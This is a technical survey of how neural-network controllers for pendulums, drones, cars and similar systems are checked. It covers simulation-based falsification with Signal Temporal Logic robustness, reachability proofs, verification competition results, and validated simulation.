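# Falsification before verification: searching simulations for failures of a learned controller, then proving the rest safe

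## Checking a learned controller by simulation and by proof

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that engineers train instead of writing by hand to steer a physical system. It takes in measurements, such as position and speed, and returns a control action, such as a torque or a turn command. Researchers have built such controllers for cars, drones and aircraft collision avoidance, where a failure can kill people, so they want to know from which starting states the controller can fail. They can simulate the system many times and look for a failure, or try to prove mathematically that none is possible. Some tools now do both, starting with simulation.

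A learned controller has to be checked together with the machine it steers. Conventional safety engineering breaks a system into items, writes a complete specification for each one and tests each item against it. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that this fails for a neural network because nobody can write down everything it ought to output. The designers have only example data, which fix the desired output at scattered points. They can, however, state what the whole system must do, for instance that two aircraft must not come within 500 feet of each other.

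### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant and the controller, each acting on the other over time, form the closed loop. A small example is the double pendulum, one of 12 benchmark problems described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The report covers the 2026 neural-controller category, the eighth so far, of ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" for verification tools. The pendulum has two massless links of length 0.5 joined end to end, each with a point mass of 0.5 at its tip. The controller applies torques T₁ and T₂ to keep both links balanced upright.

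Four numbers describe the pendulum at any moment: the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the links from the upward vertical, and the rates ω₁ and ω₂ at which those angles change. These four numbers are the state. With the competition's parameters (gravity set to 1, no friction), and with a₁ and a₂ for the angular accelerations, the equations of motion are

2a₁ + a₂ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) − ω₂² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 4 sin θ₁ = 8T₁

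a₁ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) + a₂ + ω₁² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 2 sin θ₂ = 8T₂

The terms 4 sin θ₁ and 2 sin θ₂ represent gravity pulling the links over. The terms with a squared rate represent the force that one swinging link exerts on the other.

A computer cannot evaluate the network at every instant (*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2023), so the controller works by sample-and-hold. At times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, a sampler reads the state, the network computes the torques, and the torques stay constant until the next reading. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) write this as a recursion in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*. If N is the network, including any scaling of its inputs and outputs, and x(t) is the state at time t, the control action in period k is uₖ = N(x(kτ)). From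 kτ to (k+1)τ, the state follows the plant's equations with uₖ held fixed. A trajectory is the path the state follows over time from one starting state. When the model contains no randomness or outside disturbance, each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

How a tool models the controller's timing can change the result. In the real loop, the network's output is held constant between updates. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, cannot model this hold and assumes that the network reacts continuously. On the competition's single pendulum, a simulation under that assumption, started from a corner of the permitted starting states, is outside the safe range at the required time. The other three tools model the hold and proved that the same controller meets the requirement. A proof or a failure applies to a particular model of the loop, which may not match the real machine.

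### Initial set and specification

A safety claim also needs an initial set, which contains every starting state the claim covers. For the double pendulum, this is a four-dimensional box in which both angles lie between 1.0 and 1.3 radians and both angular rates lie between 1.0 and 1.3 radians per second. Both links start 57 to 74 degrees from upright and are still falling.

The specification is a precise statement of what every trajectory must do or avoid. The competition supplies two controllers for the double pendulum, under the names "less robust" and "more robust", and gives each its own specification:

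| Controller | Update period | Time window | All four state variables must stay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less robust | 0.05 s | 1 s | [−1.7, 2] |
| More robust | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | [−1.5, 1.5] |

In both cases the network acts 20 times. The second box is tight, because a link that starts at 1.3 radians and keeps turning at 1.3 radians per second passes 1.5 radians after about 0.15 s, so the controller has about eight updates to slow it down.

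The unsafe set is everything outside the permitted box. Other benchmarks require the system to reach a target, sometimes while avoiding an obstacle. For example, a car must reach a small parking region within 10 s. For each kind of requirement, one can also define the robustness, a number that measures by how much a trajectory meets or misses the requirement. Search programs use this number as a guide.

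### What a simulation shows

A simulation computes one trajectory from one starting state. If the trajectory leaves the permitted box, that starting state is a counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that the controller is safe on the whole initial set. A narrow violation still needs confirmation, because simulators use rounding and finite time steps. If the trajectory stays inside the box, the engineer has evidence about that starting state but no guarantee about those next to it.

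More simulations do not remove this difficulty. A grid over the double pendulum's initial set with a spacing of 0.01 has 31 values in each of four dimensions, or 923,521 starting states, and infinitely many others lie between any two neighbours. No finite batch of simulations can establish a claim about all of them, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. Neighbouring states often behave alike, but a proof that relies on this needs a guaranteed bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories can drift apart, and the samples alone do not supply one. For some controllers the bound would have to be very loose. The controller in the competition's aircraft benchmark picks the best-scoring of nine instructions to the pilot, so two almost identical encounters can receive different instructions and then follow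 different paths.

A controller is unsafe if the trajectory from some starting state in the initial set X₀ violates the specification, and safe if the trajectory from every starting state in X₀ satisfies it. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) observes that the two problems differ only by a negation, but that showing a controller is unsafe is much easier, because a search for one bad state does not have to be exhaustive. The search also needs fewer assumptions, since a program that only runs simulations can treat the network and the plant as black boxes. This search is called falsification, and the program that does it is called a falsifier. A falsifier that finds no violation does not guarantee that the controller is safe.

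### What reachability analysis shows

To prove safety, a tool has to handle all the starting states at once. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can visit from the initial set. If the reachable set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the controller is safe. No algorithm can decide in general whether a nonlinear system such as the double pendulum reaches a given state. Clavière and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the plant rather than the network, because it remains even with a simple controller.

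Verification tools avoid this problem by computing an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually larger than it. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, which completes the proof.

The computation proceeds one control period at a time, starting from a geometric shape that encloses the initial set. The tool propagates this shape through the network layer by layer to enclose every control action the network could return. It then advances the plant by one period for all the enclosed states and actions, and adds bounds on the numerical error. Clavière and colleagues compute two enclosures at this point. The tighter one covers the moment of the next reading, and the next cycle starts from it. The larger one covers the whole period, and they check it against the unsafe set because a trajectory could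 leave the permitted region and return between two readings. They criticise an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance controller for examining only separate instants.

Xie and Alanwar prove by induction that the computed enclosure contains the true reachable set at every step, for a loop whose state moves from one step to the next by a map Φ. Let Rₖ be the true reachable set after k steps and Eₖ the computed enclosure, with E₀ = R₀. Suppose Eₖ contains Rₖ. Then Φ(Eₖ) contains Φ(Rₖ), because every point in Rₖ is also in Eₖ. The tool builds Eₖ₊₁ to contain Φ(Eₖ), and Φ(Rₖ) is Rₖ₊₁, so Eₖ₊₁ contains Rₖ₊₁, which completes the induction.

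A verification tool is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation exists in the model. A sound tool is not necessarily useful, because a program that answered "unknown" to every question would also be sound.

### When the enclosure touches the unsafe set

If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, this proves neither that the system is safe nor that it is unsafe. The overlap may contain states that some trajectory visits, or only states that the approximation added. Xie and Alanwar state that their tool's answer "UNKNOWN" carries no information because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures.

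The 2026 competition includes a clear case of a harmless proof failure, in which the controller was safe but one tool could not prove it. The task in the quadrotor benchmark is to prove that a neural controller brings a small drone to a set altitude and holds it there. JuliaReach's simulations looked correct, but the tool completed a proof only after its developers shrank the initial set to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. CORA proved the claim for the full initial set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in just under an hour by splitting the set into pieces. For the spacecraft docking benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report simulations that look fine but no proof from any tool, so these results don't establish whether the controller is safe on its full initial set.

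### How the error grows

An enclosure that is slightly too large after one control period can be useless after twenty, because each period starts from the oversized enclosure of the one before. For example, suppose a state x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the controller returns u = −x/2, and the plant moves to x + u. Each step then halves the state's distance from zero. A tool that stores the ranges of x and u separately correctly computes that u lies between −1/2 and 1/2, but loses the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. It must therefore include the impossible case of x = 1 with u = 1/2, so its enclosure of the next state runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The enclosure grows by half again at every further step. After 20 steps, the true states lie within a millionth of zero, while the enclosure extends to about 3,300 on either side.

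Real tools lose information in the same way. The shapes that suit the plant's equations differ from those that suit a neural network, so a tool that chains two existing programs has to convert between the two kinds of shape twice in every control cycle. Schilling and colleagues found that each conversion discards some of the dependencies between variables and that the accumulated error, known as the wrapping effect, "quickly renders the result useless". They instead kept the previous cycle's description of the plant's state and updated only the control inputs, which preserves most of the dependencies.

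The choice of approximation inside a single step matters too. Xie and Alanwar analyzed an oscillator whose damping varies with its position through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function common in neural networks. They ran two analyses that differed only in the kind of polynomial that replaced the sigmoid. The enclosure from the standard Taylor polynomials was 2.7 times the size of the one from Chebyshev polynomials after 17 steps, 7.8 times after 20, and 30 times after 21. The Taylor computation broke down one step later. The Chebyshev enclosure stayed close to the simulated trajectories for all 100 steps and proved the system safe. With the Taylor analysis alone, the result for this safe system would have been "unknown".

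Frequent control updates make a proof even harder, since every update is another pass through the network. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail on the competition's cart-and-pole benchmark, where the controller acts 500 times, once every 0.02 s for 10 s. CORA completed a proof on this benchmark only for a smaller initial set, with each side cut to 40% of its original length.

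### Two questions about a partly checked initial set

Smaller initial sets give tighter enclosures, so engineers commonly divide a large initial set into boxes, called cells, and analyze each one separately. The tool then proves some cells safe, finds a confirmed counterexample in others, and does neither in the rest. Since simulations are quick and proofs can take minutes or hours, it makes sense to search for counterexamples first and then attempt proofs only on the unfalsified remainder, the part of the initial set where the search found none.

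This approach raises two questions. The first is how to make such a map in practice, which involves searching for violations, confirming each one, trying to prove the rest safe, and dividing whatever stays unknown. The second is what we can conclude, without a proof, about the regions where the search found no violations.

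## How falsifiers search for a violation

A falsifier could simulate from random starting states and stop at the first violation. Most falsifiers also measure how close each safe trajectory came to a violation and use that measurement to choose what to simulate next. This requires a specification against which a program can score each trajectory.

### Signal Temporal Logic

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or pressure. A formula combines inequalities using "not", "and", "or", and the operators "always" and "eventually", which each have a time window.

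One example concerns a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which is a network with a memory of earlier inputs. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, required its pressure p to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35:

always[30, 35] (p ≥ 87 and p ≤ 87.5)

A second example has operators inside operators. A neural network holds a magnet above a coil at a position set by the user, called the reference. Let e be the distance between the magnet and its reference, and let c = 0.005 + 0.03 |Ref| be the permitted error. The requirement is

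always[1, 37] (e > c → eventually[0, 2] always[0, 1] (e < c))

The inner windows are measured from each moment the outer "always" covers. Whenever the error exceeds the tolerance, a full second with the error below the tolerance must therefore begin within 2 seconds.

### Computing the robustness

A trajectory either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, and its robustness measures by how much. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the standard rules for computing robustness, written ρ(φ, t) for formula φ at time t.

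| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ → ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a, b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |

A program applies the rules from the inside of the formula outwards, and the value at time 0 is the robustness of the whole trajectory. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative value that it violates it. Suppose a simulation of the condenser gives these pressures:

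| Time (s) | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure p | 87.30 | 87.38 | 87.44 | 87.41 | 87.33 | 87.25 |
| p − 87 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 87.5 − p | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

"And" takes the smaller margin at each moment, which gives the last row. "Always" takes the minimum of that row, so the robustness is 0.06. The trajectory satisfies the requirement and comes closest to violating it at second 32, which is called its critical time. If the requirement used "eventually" instead of "always", the robustness would be the row's maximum, 0.25.

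The magnet's formula works the same way but has more layers. Suppose the reference is 2, so that c = 0.065, and the errors at seconds 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02. The error at second 1 exceeds c, so the result depends on the part after the arrow. The one-second windows starting at seconds 1, 2 and 3 have worst margins of −0.235, −0.055 and 0.015. "Eventually" takes the best of these, 0.015, so the magnet settles just in time. If the error at second 3 were 0.07, the best margin would be −0.005 and the trajectory would violate the requirement.

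### Falsification as minimisation

A violation is a trajectory with negative robustness, so a falsifier tries to make the robustness as small as possible:

minimise ρ(φ, trajectory from x₀ under input u), over all x₀ in the initial set and all permitted inputs u

A falsifier can stop at the first negative value and does not need to find the true minimum. The double pendulum has no outside input, so the falsifier searches only over the four numbers of the starting state.

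Many systems also respond to an input that varies over time, such as a driver's use of the pedals. An arbitrary signal has infinitely many values, so most falsifiers describe it by its values at a few control points and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven control points describe the throttle and three the brake, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three points, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window and the robustness is 0.42. Full throttle at all seven points raises the peak to 120.2 and lowers the robustness to −0.21, which makes that input a counterexample.

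### Searches that only run simulations

Uniform random sampling draws each candidate independently and uses only the sign of the robustness. If a fraction p of the search space leads to a violation, the chance that N simulations all miss it is (1 − p)^N. With 1,500 simulations, this chance is 22% for p = 1/1,000 and 98.5% for p = 1/100,000. Failure regions can easily be that small when there are many control points. A region that spans a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions fills one ten-billionth of the space.

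Simulated annealing moves from one candidate to another nearby. It always accepts a move that lowers the robustness, and it accepts a move that raises the robustness by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A move that raises the robustness by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 0.1 and less than 1% at T = 0.02. The search can therefore escape poor local minima early on, and later it rejects most moves that raise the robustness.

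CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the search space. In each round it

1. draws a batch of candidates from the distribution and simulates them,
2. ranks them by robustness,
3. moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, and
4. stretches the distribution along directions in which recent steps succeeded.

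The cross-entropy method is simpler. It might draw 100 candidates, keep the ten with the lowest robustness, fit a new distribution to those ten, and draw again from it. Both methods can concentrate too early on a region that looks promising but contains no violation.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are slow to run. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the robustness of each untried candidate and gives an uncertainty for that prediction. The next simulation tests a candidate with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, object that such methods scale poorly with the number of input parameters, and that the fitted model relates inputs directly to robustness without representing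 how the system moves.

### Gradients through the network

A gradient-based search uses the closed loop's response to small changes. Yaghoubi and Fainekos proceed as follows:

1. Simulate the current candidate. Find the critical time t* and the point z* at which the trajectory would start to violate the formula.
2. Replace the robustness, which has kinks wherever the minimum or maximum switches, by the smooth quantity J = ½‖x(t*) − z*‖².
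3. Linearise the closed loop, including the network, along the trajectory. This gives matrices A(t) and B(t) that describe how small changes in the state x and the input w alter the rate of change of x.
4. Set λ(t*) = x(t*) − z* and solve dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ backwards to time 0. The vector λ(t) measures how J responds to a small change in the state at time t.
5. Change the starting state by −hλ(0) and the input at each time by −hB(t)ᵀλ(t), where h is a small step size. Clip both to their permitted ranges.
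6. Simulate again. If the robustness fell, continue with a larger step, and otherwise try a smaller one.

In the halving loop from the previous section, the state after three steps is an eighth of the starting state, so changing the starting state by 0.08 changes the final state by 0.01. The backward pass therefore computes the gradient of J with respect to the starting state as (x₃ − z*)/8.

The method needs smooth activation functions in the network. It does not need the system's equations, because Simulink, a widely used modelling program, can supply the linearisations. It also changes the input at every moment instead of at a few control points. However, it only descends from its starting point and can stop in a local minimum, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos combine it with random sampling or simulated annealing.

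In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) train a second neural network to estimate the inverse sensitivity, which is the change in the starting state that would shift the state at time t by a chosen amount. In the halving loop, shifting the state by 0.01 after three steps requires changing the starting state by 0.08. The search picks a target in the unsafe set, moves the starting state by the estimated amount and repeats, with regular simulations to correct the accumulated error. On benchmarks with neural controllers and up to six state variables, it needed fewer iterations than the established tool S-TaLiRo.

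Other falsifiers learn a model of the whole closed loop and search that instead. Kötz and colleagues fit a neural network to the system's motion, convert it into explicit formulas and use a numerical optimiser to find the input with the lowest robustness. They then run this input on the original system. If it causes no violation, they add the trajectory to the training data and repeat.

Their optimiser needs gradients, so they replace the maximum of a₁, …, aₘ with the smooth approximation (1/k) log(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)), and use a similar formula for the minimum. For the values 0.1 and 0.3, the approximation gives 0.56 at k = 2, the setting they used, and 0.30 at k = 50. A small k gives smoother gradients but a less accurate robustness value. This inaccuracy is another reason to check the result with the exact rules on the original system.

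### S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI

Three toolkits package these searches for engineers.

| Tool | Takes in | Searches over | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo, Ψ-TaLiRo | A simulator, a temporal-logic formula, and ranges for starting states and inputs | Starting states and control points | The least robust trajectory found, with its starting state and input |
| Breach | A simulator, an STL formula, and a description of the input's shape | Starting states and the parameters of that shape | Violating trajectories, and the robustness of each simulated candidate |
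| VerifAI | A simulator, a formula or scoring function, and a description of the surroundings | Features of the scene, such as positions, angles and lighting | A table of failures |

S-TaLiRo runs in Matlab and includes uniform sampling and simulated annealing. Ψ-TaLiRo, its Python version, lets users plug in their own optimisers. It also contains Part-X, which estimates how much of the search space leads to violations.

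Breach, also a Matlab toolbox, offers several input shapes, including constant steps, straight-line segments and pulses. Other falsifiers use it to compute robustness. Dreossi and colleagues used Breach on an emergency braking system with a camera. They note that a tool of this kind can also sample the search space to approximate the validity domain, the set of inputs for which the system meets its specification.

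VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, is for systems that perceive their surroundings, so the search has to vary what a camera sees. Users can describe the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios. A Scenic program places objects in relation to one another and gives probability distributions for anything it doesn't fix. It might put a car on a road, turned by up to 10 degrees from the lane's direction, and require that the camera can see it. Each run produces one concrete scene. VerifAI can draw scenes at random or search with simulated annealing, cross-entropy or Bayesian optimisation.

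VerifAI saves each failure as a row in a table that records the scene's feature values and the robustness. The user can then look for what the failures share, for instance by clustering the rows or finding the directions in which they vary most. If most failures have the same lighting, they can add training images with that lighting.

### Results on neural benchmarks

The ARCH competition also has a falsification category. In 2026 each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) give results for two systems with neural controllers, the magnet and the steam condenser.

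The magnet has three requirements. The first, NN, is the formula given earlier. The second is a variant that raises the factor 0.03 in the tolerance to 0.04, which permits a larger error and so makes violations rarer. The third, NNx, requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 within one second of the start, come near 2 shortly afterwards and stay there from second 2 to second 3. The reference may range from 1 to 3 for the first two requirements, but only from 1.95 to 2.05 for NNx.

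The participating tools search in different ways:

- ARIsTEO fits a simple model to the simulations and searches that model.
- ATheNA uses simulated annealing on a mixture of the robustness and a score that its developers wrote by hand.
- ForeSee combines CMA-ES with a search through the parts of the formula.
- ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation in Ψ-TaLiRo.
- GLLMPro asks a language model for inputs.

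The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded, with the mean number of simulations in the successful trials in brackets. It covers the version of the competition that fixes the input's format, which for NN means a reference with exactly three constant segments.

| Method | NN | NN with β = 0.04 | NNx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 (277.2) | not reported | 8 (457.1) |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (129.2) | 4 (357.8) | 10 (141.5) |
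| ATheNA | 10 (52.9) | 1 (305.0) | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee | 10 (126.6) | 5 (808.8) | 0 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (158.2) | 10 (170.1) | not reported |

The organisers' checking program did not confirm the ARIsTEO and ATheNA results on the magnet, a problem that the next section takes up.

The means can mislead because they leave out failed trials. On the variant with β = 0.04, ARIsTEO's mean is less than half of ForeSee's. But if each failed trial ran all 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO needed about 2,600 per counterexample, ForeSee about 2,300 and ATheNA about 13,800. The tools also had different advantages. ATheNA's developers studied the model first, and for NN they gave 80% of the weight to their own score, which favours a low reference at second 20. ConBO-LS had only 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together.

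On NN with a fixed input format, random search found a violation in every trial but needed the most simulations. In the other version of the competition, participants choose the input format, provided that the reference jumps at most once every 3 seconds. Random search succeeded in all ten trials of that version, with a mean of 38.6 simulations. ForeSee averaged 72.9, ATheNA 198.3 and ConBO-LS 366.9, while ARIsTEO succeeded in only three trials. Roughly one random input in 39 seems to violate the requirement, and when failures are that common, guiding the search helps little. The teams' choices of format may also explain some of the difference.

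Kötz and colleagues report much lower counts on the magnet. With a budget of ten runs of the original system per trial, they found violations of NN in all ten trials, with a mean of 3.0 runs, of the β = 0.04 variant in all ten, with a mean of 2.4, and of NNx in six, with a mean of 4.8. These numbers are not directly comparable with the competition's, because Kötz and colleagues let their optimiser change the reference freely. Its counterexamples for the first two requirements change the reference so often that the magnet never has time to settle.

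### The steam condenser

No tool that reported on the steam condenser in 2026 found a violation, although the controller does have violations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos, who introduced the benchmark, had already found some with their gradient method. The only input is the steam flow, which can vary between 3.99 and 4.01. They ran each search 50 times, with up to 60 seconds per run:

| Search | Runs with a violation | Mean simulations | Mean lowest robustness |
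|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Uniform random with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 87.48 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 62.26 | −0.0016 |

The combined searches switched to gradient descent after 50 random samples, or 30 annealing steps, without improvement. When started from three constant inputs, gradient descent alone reduced the robustness from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, then stopped without finding a violation.

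FReaK, a more recent tool, fits a linear model to the simulations, computes that model's reachable set and picks the least robust trajectory inside it. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that, when participants could choose the input's format, FReaK also found a violation of the condenser's requirement in all ten trials, using a mean of 45.1 simulations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, so an engineer who saw only that year's results might have concluded that this controller was safe.

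### Language models as falsifiers

A language model can use the names of a system's variables before the first simulation, when a numerical optimiser has no information about the system. Two groups built falsifiers on this idea in 2026.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues prompt a model with the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent simulations. For each simulation, the prompt lists the input, the robustness, some output values and the critical time. The model outputs one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats. For the car that must stay below 120, an open-weight model reasoned that high throttle and low brake were needed, and its first input was a counterexample. In a separate comparison, the small model GPT-5 nano needed 25.2 simulations on average when the prompt contained only numbers, and failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt included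 the names and the formula, it succeeded in every run and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

In the main experiment, with GPT-5 mini and at most 100 simulations per run, this method came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition tools. It did badly on most of the neural benchmarks. It found a violation of NN in only one run out of ten, after 97 simulations, while random search finds one in every run, after 38.6 simulations on average. It never found a violation of the β = 0.04 variant or the condenser's requirement. On NNx, however, it found a violation on the first simulation in all ten runs. The variable names cannot explain this success, because GPT-5 nano did equally well with the numbers-only prompt. The first guess may have been an extreme input, which uniform sampling rarely draws. Kötz and colleagues begin with inputs that take only the highest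 or lowest permitted values, because these often violate simple requirements quickly.

GLLMPro, the competition's language-model tool, did better on the magnet. It prompts GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time and discards any that are invalid or repeated. It was the only tool to find a violation of the β = 0.04 variant in all ten trials. Its larger budget probably helped. On NN it used a median of 113 simulations, so half of its trials would have failed with a limit of 100.

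Language models also take longer per step. GPT-5 mini took 81.8 seconds per iteration on the car model, so the method is useful mainly when each simulation is slow or expensive. Both groups used models released in 2025. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that larger models with more reasoning usually needed fewer simulations, so newer ones may do better.

### Why searches fail

A search guided by robustness works only if the robustness falls as candidates get closer to a violation, but sometimes it stays flat. For example, the car benchmark includes requirements on how long the gearbox must stay in a gear. Gears take whole-number values, so the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and small changes to the input have no effect on it. With GPT-5 mini, the method of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues failed on two of these requirements in every run.

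The robustness can also jump. With the aircraft controller from the previous section, this can happen when a tiny change in the starting state switches the instruction to the pilot. Low robustness at one starting state is then weak evidence of low robustness at nearby states, and the jump can't be predicted from the gradient.

Formulas that mix quantities with different scales are also difficult. One requirement on the car states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, an input must keep the engine slow but make the car fast. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 30. The engine condition fails by 400 and the speed limit holds by 5. The rule for "→" returns the larger number, so the robustness is 400. Raising the speed to 34 brings the car closer to its limit but leaves the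 robustness at 400. ForeSee avoids this by choosing one part of the formula at a time to measure numerically and checking the others only for true or false.

The choice of control points can make violations rare or remove them from the search space. For one of the gearbox requirements, random search with one input format found a violation in only one of ten trials, after 923 simulations. With the competition's fixed format, it found one in all ten trials, after an average of 20.5 simulations.

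Finally, the failure region can be very narrow. For the steam condenser, the permitted pressure band is 0.5 wide, and the counterexamples that Yaghoubi and Fainekos found went outside it by less than 0.002 on average. A violation that small could also come from numerical error in the simulator.

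## When a simulated violation counts as a counterexample

A falsifier's report of a violation can support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The simulator computed a trajectory with negative robustness.
2. The mathematical model has a trajectory that violates the specification.
3. The physical system would fail.

To move from claim 1 to claim 2, an engineer must rule out numerical error and confirm that the program simulated the intended model with permitted inputs and checked the result against the intended specification. Claim 3 also needs evidence that the model matches the machine closely enough, or a trial on the machine itself. If claim 2 holds, no safety proof for that model can succeed.

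### How numerical error creates or hides a violation

Simulators cannot solve most equations of motion exactly, so they advance in short time steps. The simplest rule, forward Euler, assumes that the state keeps its current rate of change for the whole step. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with acceleration −x at position x, released at rest from x = 1. In the exact motion, the weight swings between 1 and −1 forever, and x² + v², where v is its speed, stays constant. Forward Euler with step h multiplies this quantity by 1 + h² at every step. With h = 0.1, the computed position reaches about 1.37 after one full swing, or 63 steps. If the specification is x ≤ 1.2, the simulator reports a violation even though the exact position never exceeds 1.

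Backward Euler uses the rate of change at the end of the step and divides x² + v² by 1 + h² at each step, so the simulated weight swings back only to x = 0.73. If x must stay below 0.9 from second 3 onwards, this simulation passes, although the true weight swings back to 1.

Shorter steps reduce both errors. With h = 0.01, forward Euler returns to 1.03. Better solvers also estimate their own error and adjust the step to keep it small, but the estimate doesn't guarantee that the actual error is small. That uncertainty matters most when the violation is narrow, as with the steam condenser.

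Sometimes the time steps are part of the model. The neural-controller competition also defines discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, using forward Euler with a step equal to the control period. A violation in one of these versions is a real counterexample for the discrete model, but it may not occur in the continuous model of the pendulum or aircraft.

### Validated simulation

A validated simulation computes a trajectory together with guaranteed bounds on the numerical error. It is a reachability analysis that starts from a single state or a tiny box. Clavière and colleagues describe the usual algorithm, which handles each time step in two stages:

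1. Find a box B that contains the trajectory during the whole step. The program guesses B and computes everywhere the state could go if its rate of change took any value that occurs in B. If the result fits inside B, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the trajectory stays in B.
2. Take an ordinary integration step, then add a bound on the error of that step, computed from B.

For example, suppose x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −x, the step is 0.1, and the guess is B = [0.9, 1]. While x is in B, its rate of change is between −1 and −0.9, so x can fall by at most 0.1 during the step and stays in [0.9, 1], which confirms the guess. A forward Euler step gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Its error is half the squared step times the second derivative, which equals x and so lies in B. The error is therefore between 0.0045 and 0.005, and x ends the step in [0.9045, 0.905]. The exact value is about 0.90484.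 A real program also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Suppose the specification requires x ≥ 0.91 throughout. The whole final interval lies below 0.91, so the violation is certain. If the limit were 0.9047, the interval would contain it and the result would be undecided. The program would have to try again with a shorter step or a more accurate integration rule.

A simulation refutes an "always" requirement only if the whole enclosure lies in the unsafe set at some moment. It refutes a requirement to reach a target only if the whole enclosure stays outside the target for the entire permitted time.

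Computers cannot store a number such as 0.2 exactly in binary, so a simulation "from 0.2" starts from a number close to it. Starting from a tiny box instead of a single point avoids this problem, because the box can contain both numbers. If the box's whole enclosure ends up in violation, every starting state in the box is a counterexample.

### A pendulum close to its limit

JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, a worked example in the tool's documentation, applies this test to the competition's single pendulum. From 0.5 s to 1 s, the angle θ from upright must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The example starts from one state, with θ = 1.2 and an angular rate of 0.2, and follows it for 11 control periods of 0.05 s. JuliaReach encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, and passes the resulting sets through the network. It then puts a box around each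 piece of the enclosure and checks whether the whole box lies at or above 1 radian. The box for 0.5 s to 0.509 s does, which proves the violation.

A second run proves that the controller meets the specification from all initial angles between 1 and 1.175 radians and all initial rates between 0 and 0.2. The largest of these angles is only 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees, below the angle of the counterexample. For the proof, JuliaReach split the initial set into 12 boxes and used an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹. The counterexample needed no splitting and a tolerance of only 10⁻⁷, because an enclosure that starts from a single state has no initial width to spread.

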